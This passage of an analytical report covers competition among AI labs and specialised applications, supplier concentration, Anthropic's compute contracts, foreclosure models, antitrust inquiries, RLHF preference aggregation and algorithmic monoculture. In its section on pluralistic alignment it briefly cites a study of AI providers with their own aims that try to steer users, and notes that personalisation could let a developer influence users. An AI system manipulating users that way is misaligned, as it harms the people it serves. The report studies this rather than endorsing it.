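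The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, may be much smaller than it looks, because Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi with a different setup, almost as high as Composer 2's score. The software around a model can apparently matter nearly as much as specialised training.

Cursor also trained the model to behave in ways its customers like. It penalised effort such as long reasoning and repeated use of tools, but each extra unit of effort added less to the penalty. A simple version of its formula is:

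penalty = 2(√(1 + x) − 1)

where x is the amount of effort. Going from 0 to 3 units adds 2 to the penalty, and so does going from 24 to 35. The model therefore learns to answer easy requests quickly without giving up on hard ones.

Composer 2 was also cheap, with a cost per task similar to that of smaller models or of large models on low-effort settings. However, Cursor compared its own cost of running Composer with other developers' prices, which include any profit margin. A specialised model also becomes outdated when the general model it was built on does. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 and K3.1, so Cursor would have to repeat much of the training to benefit from them.

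### The dispute over medical AI

Two large comparisons in medicine reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that doctors use to look up medical evidence. The general models did better on a set of 1,000 test items. Peer reviewers objected that the answers might have been in those models' training data, so the researchers added 100 questions from practising doctors, and the general models did better on those too. The final version appeared in June 2026 with newer models.

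Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence when they compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45 percent of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15 percent, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

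The researchers scored each system by subtracting its percentage of losses from its percentage of wins, averaged over its three rivals. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. GPT-5.5 may have scored low partly because its answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

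| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from a ChatGPT service for organisations | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 US states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Preferred | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, doctors preferred the kind of product that the questions came from. Bias may not be the only reason. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, each study mainly tested questions that suited the kind of product that won.

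The disagreement also involves commercial interests. OpenEvidence accused the first group of wanting to build a competing product and asked the journal to retract the article. The researchers stood by their results and said they had made the required disclosures. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians, although none of the authors work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only about 1 percent completed the survey.

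Still, OpenEvidence also won among doctors who didn't have an account with it and, by a smaller margin (+14.1 for accuracy), on a separate set of public questions. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, however, doctors at several centres gave ChatGPT-5 Thinking higher blinded ratings than either OpenEvidence or Prof. Valmed. The results most likely differ because the better product depends on the question, which would give hospitals a reason to keep using both.

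### Specialised labs and specialised applications

None of these medical comparisons shows that OpenEvidence needs its own model, because doctors rated whole products, including their sources and how they present answers. Specialised products can succeed with very different amounts of model training.

| Product | Starting point | What the seller added |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | None | Full pre-training on financial and general text |
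| MedGemma | Google's own Gemma 3 | Medical training |
| Composer 2 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | More pre-training on code, and reinforcement learning |
| Doctorina | Existing language models | Software that organises a medical consultation |

Bloomberg acted fully as a specialised lab. Cursor is also a specialised lab, but it depends on another company for the most expensive stage of training. Doctorina is a specialised application, and *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models (2026)* describes its separate components for reasoning, talking to the patient and writing up the conclusion. Such software can be expensive to run. The same paper cites a test in which medical agents were only modestly more accurate than the models alone but used more than ten times as many tokens.

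Investors increasingly argue for specialised applications. Contrary Research argues that general models are becoming interchangeable, so lasting profits will go to systems that fit into a company's daily work and use its private data. It also expects only a handful of rich developers to keep building the best general models. In a survey for ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI*, about 70 percent of companies building AI products said they focused on applications for particular industries. Both firms invest in such companies, but their view fits the examples in the table, where only Bloomberg trained its model from scratch.

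### Sending each task to a suitable model

Specialised models might have a better chance if customers didn't have to choose between them. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a system called expert orchestration. Programs called judges score many models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and freedom from bias. A router then uses those scores to send each request to a suitable model or split it among several. The router can choose a model in advance, or collect several answers and keep the best one, which costs more.

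Suppose half of a company's requests concern law. A legal model gets 90 percent of the legal requests right and 60 percent of the others, while a general model gets 80 percent of both right. A router that always picks the better model for each request would raise overall accuracy from the general model's 80 percent to 85 percent, but one that always picks the worse model would lower it to 70 percent. If the router is equally reliable on both kinds of request, it has to choose correctly more than two thirds of the time to beat the general model alone. If the general model improves to 90 percent on everything, the legal model is useful only if it is cheaper or faster.

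Most of the authors work for Martian, a company that develops routing technology. They support their proposal with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that total output is highest when everyone specialises, even if one party is best at everything. But Ricardo's argument depends on limited time. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him, because she can't do legal work while she is typing. A developer can run many copies of its best model, so its limit is computing power. It therefore has a reason to send easy requests to a small model, but it can use one of its own.

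Quirke and colleagues also acknowledge that most people like to use one assistant for everything, so a better specialised model may never reach them. A router could solve this, but whoever controls it would decide which labs get customers. A general developer that controlled the router could favour its own models.

### Enterprise products

Enterprise buyers pay for work that AI completes correctly and within company rules. Their suppliers include the general labs, older software companies and newer specialists such as Harvey and Legora, which serve lawyers. Sellers of coding agents are moving from a fixed price per user to charging by use, according to Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*. Charging by use earns them more when their agents do more work, but also when the agents waste tokens, at least until customers compare the cost of finished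 tasks.

Gartner identifies the labs' move into direct competition with application companies as a defining change of 2026. The change has been fast in coding, where Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on the labs' own agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Spending on other coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, which implies a starting figure of about $3.4 billion. The labs' share of the coding market therefore rose from roughly 22 percent to 71 percent.

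This is partly what Raghu predicted for valuable work. Claude Code is a specialised system, with tools and instructions for programming, but a general lab built it around a general model. The independent companies also grew quickly, and when their products use the labs' models, some of their revenue goes to the labs.

Coding may be unusually easy for general labs to enter, since their own programmers can test the product and a computer can check much of the work. But in other business software, Menlo Ventures finds that established companies have 91 percent of AI spending in IT, 88 percent in data science and 68 percent in human resources, and are gaining share. They probably benefit from already holding the records an agent needs, and they have kept their customers without necessarily training their own models.

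### Productivity products

The main sellers of productivity products are general labs and office-software companies. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are all meant to help with many small tasks, such as writing an email or explaining a spreadsheet. Breadth and convenience matter more for these products than being the best at any one task, because users lose time when they move work between tools.

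Many of these products charge a fixed monthly fee, which gives the seller different incentives from usage-based pricing. If a subscription is $20 a month and each request costs the seller one cent, the seller makes $15 on a subscriber who sends 500 requests a month and loses $10 on one who sends 3,000. The seller wants people to find the product useful enough to renew, but has a reason to limit heavy use or answer some requests with a cheaper model.

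The case for specialised labs is weakest in this market. A student who already pays for a general assistant may not want another subscription for help with essays. Specialists can still sell tools that do one task much better. They can also sell through a larger company's software, but then they depend on a possible competitor for access to users.

### Consumer entertainment

Entertainment products, such as Character.AI's chatbots and Midjourney's image generator, compete for people's free time. Consumers pay little for AI on average. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that 1.8 billion people used AI but that consumers spent only $12 billion a year on it. If every user paid $20 a month, the total would be $432 billion a year, so the firm concluded that only about 3 percent paid. Even among ChatGPT's weekly users, only about 5 percent subscribed.

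A company with so many free users may turn to advertising, which pays more when people return often and stay longer. Companion products can hold people's attention for hours. According to Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, a quarter of South Korean teenagers spend an average of 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on the chatbot zeta. But only 12 percent of online adults in the US and UK regarded AI as a friend or companion.

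Small, cheap models suit long conversations, because each reply costs money and few users pay. Long conversations also require traits that an enterprise buyer might dislike, such as staying in character or keeping the conversation going. Specialised training therefore has a clearer purpose here than in office work. But a companion company could start from an open-weight model, as Cursor did.

General labs are already entering creative entertainment. According to a16z, Google's image model Nano Banana contributed a lot to Gemini's growth in 2025. It reported that Gemini's desktop users had increased 155 percent in a year, compared with 23 percent for ChatGPT. People who come to Gemini to make pictures can then use it for other tasks, so a general lab can afford to offer image creation at a loss, whereas an image company such as Midjourney has to earn its money from the images themselves.

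The companionship market may be harder for the general labs to enter. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals may not want to risk its reputation by putting its name on a romantic chatbot. That leaves room for separate companies, although a general lab could supply the model for a product sold under another company's name.

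## Public records on the chips, clouds and laws the labs share

A company that builds its product on another developer's model also depends on that developer's suppliers. Most labs use the same few chipmakers and cloud companies, so even in a market with many competing labs, they could all depend on a single supplier.

### Concentration at each step

Besides his indexes for models, Akimitsu collected concentration figures for the industries that supply them.

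| Step | Share of the largest supplier or suppliers | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter | 19% (one developer) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| AI chips | 86% (one company) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one of three makers) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
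| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Factories in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, make 92 percent of the most advanced processors.

Akimitsu argues that public debate focuses on models, the least concentrated layer. That ranking depends on measuring models by use. Measured by enterprise spending, as in Menlo Ventures' survey, the concentration index for models is about 4,070, nearly three times that of cloud computing and close to that of memory.

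A lab can avoid Nvidia more easily than it can avoid TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Google, Amazon and AMD all design competing chips, and Goldstein and Salib cite Google's as an example of a large company breaking into a near-monopoly. But TSMC manufactures those chips too.

A supplier with few competitors can cause harm by raising its price or by failing to deliver. The effect of a higher price depends on the input's share of total cost. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1 percent, but the chip can't be made without it. Akimitsu cites gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 99 percent of it and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

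The price of computing matters a great deal to labs. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If it had paid 10 percent more, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $1.55 billion.

### Anthropic's contracts

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale describes the lab's suppliers in unusual detail. The 2 November version listed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may never have to pay the full amount, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to conditions or termination rights.

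The table combines figures from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The Broadcom figure comes from a September draft of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
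| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | After a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The minimums make changing clouds expensive. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services, it would generally still owe the other $30 billion. It can buy from several clouds at once, as its own customers buy from several labs, but it would save little by moving work between them before the contracts end.

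The SpaceXAI contract is more flexible but riskier, because either side can cancel it. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is almost as much as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power with three months' notice.

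SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, would also lose a lot of revenue if it lost Anthropic's business. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to the supplier's total revenue. The contract equals 63 percent of revenue at SpaceX and 39 percent at Broadcom, but only 4.1 percent at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 1.5 percent at Amazon. Anthropic probably has much less bargaining power with the three big cloud companies, which could lose its business without serious damage.

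Contracts this large may also leave less room for smaller labs. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, while the next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. The exact shares are uncertain because the tally comes from an investor news service and combines firm orders with contracts counted at their maximum possible value. But if computing power stays scarce, as Anthropic expects, a new lab may find that OpenAI and Anthropic have already reserved much of the supply.

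Anthropic can afford such commitments partly because investors keep funding it. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A specialised lab with a few hundred million dollars couldn't credibly sign a ten-year contract like this.

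### Suppliers that also invest

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it. They also use its models and own shares in the company. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

Some of Amazon's and Google's funding for Anthropic depends on how much computing Anthropic uses. In 2026, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google bought about $10 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts.

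Amazon's full $20 billion investment would pay for 18 percent of Anthropic's minimum purchases from Amazon, and Google's full $30 billion would pay for 25 percent of Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest. Critics sometimes call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales, but here that applies to only part of the spending.

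Broadcom's arrangement is closer to a pure loan from supplier to customer. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

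These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each investor can waive its own cap. A supplier would have more influence over Anthropic through computing contracts than through shareholder votes.

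A supplier's stake in a lab can protect the lab from that supplier. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon values its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion. A 10 percent fall in that value would cost Amazon about $24 billion, roughly what it receives from Anthropic's minimum purchases in two years. Amazon therefore has a strong reason not to damage Anthropic with poor service. However, an investor with a large stake in a competitor also has less reason to compete hard against it, which could hurt users.

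### How worse service can shut out rivals

Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of an important input to weaken its rivals in another market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models how an AI developer could do this without raising its price.

The developer in the model sells access to application makers and also sells an application of its own. It decides how quickly to answer each company's requests, how much text to accept and which features to offer. Customers then choose an application by its price and quality. The quality of each application is:

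Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of the developer's service, e is the application maker's own work, and α is the importance of the service. Besanson judges α to be 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing. If α is 0.75 and the developer lowers q by 0.2, the application's quality falls by 0.15. To compensate, the application maker would have to raise e by 0.6, three times the drop in q.

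Poor service moves some customers to the developer's own application. It also discourages the rival from investing, since improvements win fewer sales from a product that is already slow. But the developer loses money if rivals close down or buy from another lab. In Besanson's model, the developer gives its own application better service than its rivals if:

αm × S × (1 − S + s) > pρη / q

The left side is the developer's gain from having a better application than its rivals. It depends on the application's profit margin (m), its market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the income the developer loses from selling access, which depends on the access price (p), the chance that a rival is in the market (ρ), and how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η).

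Suppose a developer makes $400,000 a month from selling model access to rival coding tools. Slowing the rivals' service would bring its own tool 10,000 subscribers, each worth $10 a month in profit, for a monthly gain of $100,000. If the rivals respond by buying 10 percent less access, the developer loses $40,000 and still comes out ahead. If they move half of their requests to another lab, it loses $200,000, which is more than it gained. It breaks even if they cut their purchases by 25 percent.

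Application makers are therefore protected mainly by being able to switch suppliers easily, which they can do to some extent. Cursor, for instance, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, and many companies already send requests to several labs. Besanson's model has only one supplier, so it probably overstates the danger for these customers. It fits better when a product relies on features that only one AI model has.

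In a two-period version of the model, a developer can also treat everyone equally at first, then let service get worse once switching has become expensive. Suppose an application maker would earn $5 million with another supplier but would have to spend $1 million to switch. The developer can worsen its service until the application maker earns only $4 million without losing the customer.

A developer might also give rival application makers late access to its new models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, while its other customers got the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. An application maker outside such a group may have to compete using an older model. Besanson accepts that keeping a dangerous model from the public can be good for society, so restricted access alone doesn't prove foreclosure. It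 would be more suspicious if the developer's own applications regularly used new models months before rival applications could.

The model is more useful for showing what affects the incentive than for measuring it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Besanson puts the gap between Google's service to itself and to its rivals at about 0.27. But the paper's formula and inputs (20 rivals, a margin of 0.40 and an α of 0.80) give a gap of at most 0.09, whatever the market shares. Some of the gap is also harmless, because it comes from the developer improving its own application. If the developer has 30 percent of the market and each rival has 5 percent, that improvement accounts for more than nine tenths of the left side of the condition, and the rest comes from serving rivals badly.

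Coding is the case to watch because Claude Code competes with tools that run on Anthropic's models. As of April, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring its own product. An outside auditor could check by sending the same requests through Claude Code and through a rival's connection, then comparing speed, error rates and usage limits.

### Competition cases and inquiries

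US authorities have studied the ties between labs and cloud companies but haven't broken them. The Federal Trade Commission published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and make it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers.

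In the most important court case, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. That September, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for distributing search and the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

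The European Commission has concentrated on access to users. In December 2025, it opened an investigation into Meta's decision to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. It told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order access for rivals while the case continued. In January 2026, it began to specify how Google must open Android features to competing AI services under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. It had opened a separate inquiry in November 2025 into whether that law should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

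The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried merger law first. It examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024 and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and decided that none of them qualified for a merger investigation. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it. Merger law applies mainly when one company gains influence or control over another, so it is poorly suited to a supplier that holds non-voting shares and a ten-year computing contract.

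The CMA can now regulate companies with lasting market power even when no merger is involved. In October 2025, it used this authority to place Google's search business under special supervision, which covers Google's AI summaries but not its Gemini assistant. A CMA inquiry had recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider the same step for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

The strongest measures in all three places concern search, phones and messaging, where a company's dominance is older and easier to prove. None regulates the price or quality of access to a frontier model.

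### Separating the layers or requiring equal access

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early. They argue that waiting would ignore harm that is already happening and leave regulators facing a richer opponent later. Anthropic's contracts support their point about timing, because the company expects to pay about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments before the end of 2030. A rule introduced then would come after much of the money had been spent.

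Separation, the most drastic remedy, would bar cloud companies from selling AI models, or labs from selling applications. A lab without applications would have no reason to slow down the companies that make them. But separation can raise prices if both layers have little competition. In the earlier Cournot example, a monopolist that supplied everything itself charged 5.50. If one monopolist instead sells model access to another, which sells the application, the first charges 5.50 for access and the second charges users 7.75. Their combined profit is 15.19, compared with 20.25 for the single monopolist.

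Equal access rules would let companies stay in several layers but require them to treat rivals as they treat themselves. Besanson's proposed version, Neutral Inference, would require equal service quality, fair terms, openness about how assistants choose between tools, and disclosure of who gets restricted models and why. Regulators could measure speed and limits fairly easily. They would find it harder to decide what counts as equal when a lab trains its model to work especially well with its own application, since nobody else's service gets worse.

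### Price regulation, public computing and waiting

Under utility-style regulation, an authority would set prices that cover a company's costs and a reasonable profit. This works fairly well for water pipes because engineers know the pipes will work. Frontier training is riskier. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on each model and only half of its models succeed. If the regulator allows a 10 percent profit on the cost of a successful model, the lab gets back $11 billion from each success and nothing from each failure. That averages $5.5 billion per model, so the lab would stop training. The regulator could also let the lab recover the cost of failures, but then the lab would have less reason to avoid them.

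Goldstein and Salib think price and quality controls would be especially harmful because a rule that lowers prices today could leave users with worse and more expensive models later. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages firms to innovate, much as a patent does. Since AI labs compete fiercely and keep improving their models, Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now", even if some market power appears.

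But Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis. Their argument is strong against capping the price of models while several labs compete, but weaker against equal access rules, which would still let a lab profit from a better model. Such rules might even increase innovation, because application makers have more reason to invest if they don't expect their supplier to undermine them.

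Public computing would give universities and small labs an alternative to the big clouds without restricting anyone. In 2023, the task force planning the US National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers, proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, less than 4 percent of what Anthropic alone owes in the year after September 2026. A public service of that size could support academic research or the fine-tuning of open-weight models, but not a new frontier developer.

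A public data centre would also need chips from the same factories. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach those suppliers because they are in foreign or state hands, which leaves export controls and subsidies for new factories as the remaining options. The argument goes too far in ASML's case, since the European Commission could act against the company if it abused its position. But an order to treat customers fairly wouldn't create a second maker of its machines, and every frontier developer will depend on ASML until one exists.

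## Experiments on one model for everyone and an agent for each user

A choice of labs gives users variety only if the labs' models behave differently. They may not, because developers train them on much of the same text and then adjust them to please an average user.

### One training signal for many people

Developers usually make that adjustment through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score, and the developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. If two answers have scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

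P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

This formula doesn't depend on who is judging. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), developers normally pool everyone's choices and fit one score to them. The paper cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which showed that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context.

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer direct answers and 40 prefer answers with caveats, a split that *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses as an example. To predict these choices, the reward model has to score direct answers 0.405 higher. That gap is small, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and β stands for the weight of that penalty. If the model started out using both styles equally, its odds of answering directly after training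 are:

odds = e^(0.405/β)

If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model answers directly 60 percent of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to about 58 to 1, and the model then answers directly 98 percent of the time. Only 2 percent of answers now include caveats, although 40 percent of the raters wanted them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this sharpening in general terms and notes that some methods keep the single score but limit how hard the developer optimises for it.

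With three or more options, the pooled score may not favour the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this kind of training implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the three blue supporters falsely rank green second, red drops to 4 points and blue wins.

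Reward models also tend to hide disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between their scores for two answers was about as wide when people disagreed as when nearly everyone agreed. A 60–40 split may therefore produce a gap much larger than 0.405 in practice.

### One model, an adaptable model and two models

Researchers call attempts to build AI that serves people with different values and tastes "pluralistic alignment". *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) says this includes covering many perspectives, letting users steer the model and representing the range of views in a population. One method trains a separate reward model for each group of users. Another treats each user's taste as a mixture of a few common preferences, so a handful of a new user's choices is enough to adapt a shared model to them.

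Suppose each of the 100 users gets 10 points of value from an answer in the style they prefer and 4 from an answer in the other style.

| Arrangement | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, always direct | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| One shared model, direct 60% of the time | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| One model that adapts and guesses the style correctly 90% of the time | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
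| Two models, with 20% of users on the wrong one | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Of the shared models that use a single style, the one that always answers directly gets the highest average rating, so a developer that looks only at average ratings would choose it. Mixing the styles is fairer but lowers the average. The other two arrangements both help the minority a lot, and which works better depends on whether the model is better at recognising a user's taste than the user is at picking a model.

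One developer could offer any of these arrangements, but two competing developers might offer only one style. If both make direct models at the same price, they get 50 users each. A developer that switched to caveats would get only the 40 users who prefer them, so neither switches. With three developers making direct models, each gets about 33 users, so one of them gains by switching. A minority group attracts its own developer only when it is larger than each developer's equal share of the market. A group of 5 percent would need more than 20 developers in the market, unless its members paid more or an existing developer adapted its model to them.

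*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which AI providers have their own aims and try to steer what users do. If providers can adapt their models to each user, and their aims meet a condition called Weak Market Alignment, competition gives every user results comparable to those from a perfectly aligned shared model. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, users may learn nothing useful from the models even when that condition holds. Guaranteeing good results then requires a stronger condition. On this analysis, personalisation matters as well as the number of providers, though a developer that knows its users well could use that knowledge to influence them.

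Personalisation works best when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Each user can have a different writing style, but two patients can't have the same appointment. Advocates of pluralistic alignment often cite Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. A developer can avoid that problem for writing style by not choosing one for the whole group, but someone still has to decide which patient gets the appointment.

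### When competitors rely on the same ranking

Sharing a model can also cause harm when its users all want the same thing. Algorithmic monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The familiar worry is that a single fault would affect everyone at once, just as a disease can wipe out the harvest in a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can lead to worse decisions even without such a fault.

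In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm either has its own human reviewers rank the candidates or buys a more accurate algorithmic ranking from the only vendor. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available. If both buy the algorithmic ranking, they get identical lists.

This can backfire, as in an example with three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's reviewers rank the good candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and third 20 percent. For the algorithm, the figures are 55, 25 and 20 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets the good candidate 80 percent of the time.

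If both firms use their own reviewers, the first hires the good candidate 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second has a 65 percent chance of doing so. Its reviewers independently rank the good candidate first 50 percent of the time and second 30 percent of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first firm has already hired their top choice. Together, the firms hire the good candidate 82.5 percent of the time, more often than with the more accurate algorithm.

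Each firm still prefers the algorithm. The table shows a firm's own chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40 percent chance, lower than the 41.3 percent each would have had if neither had bought it.

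Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. A firm choosing second then gains from using an independent ranking instead of the first firm's. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

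Not every shared algorithm has this effect. In the example, an algorithm that put the good candidate in the top two 90 percent of the time would beat independent reviewers. The theorem is most relevant when a shared model is only slightly better than what it replaces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

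### Whether labs' models make different mistakes

If firms bought their rankings from different labs, they might get the fresh opinion that Kleinberg and Raghavan found valuable. But that depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

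In one set of results, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. In another set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, agreement was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but accuracy mattered more. By Kim and colleagues' estimates for the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from the same company would give the same wrong answer to about 62 percent of the questions they both missed. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74 percent. As labs improve their models, the remaining mistakes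 may therefore become more alike. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models that all give the right answer would be counted as making the same error.

Quirke and colleagues partly base their proposal for combining many models on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If three independent models are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time.

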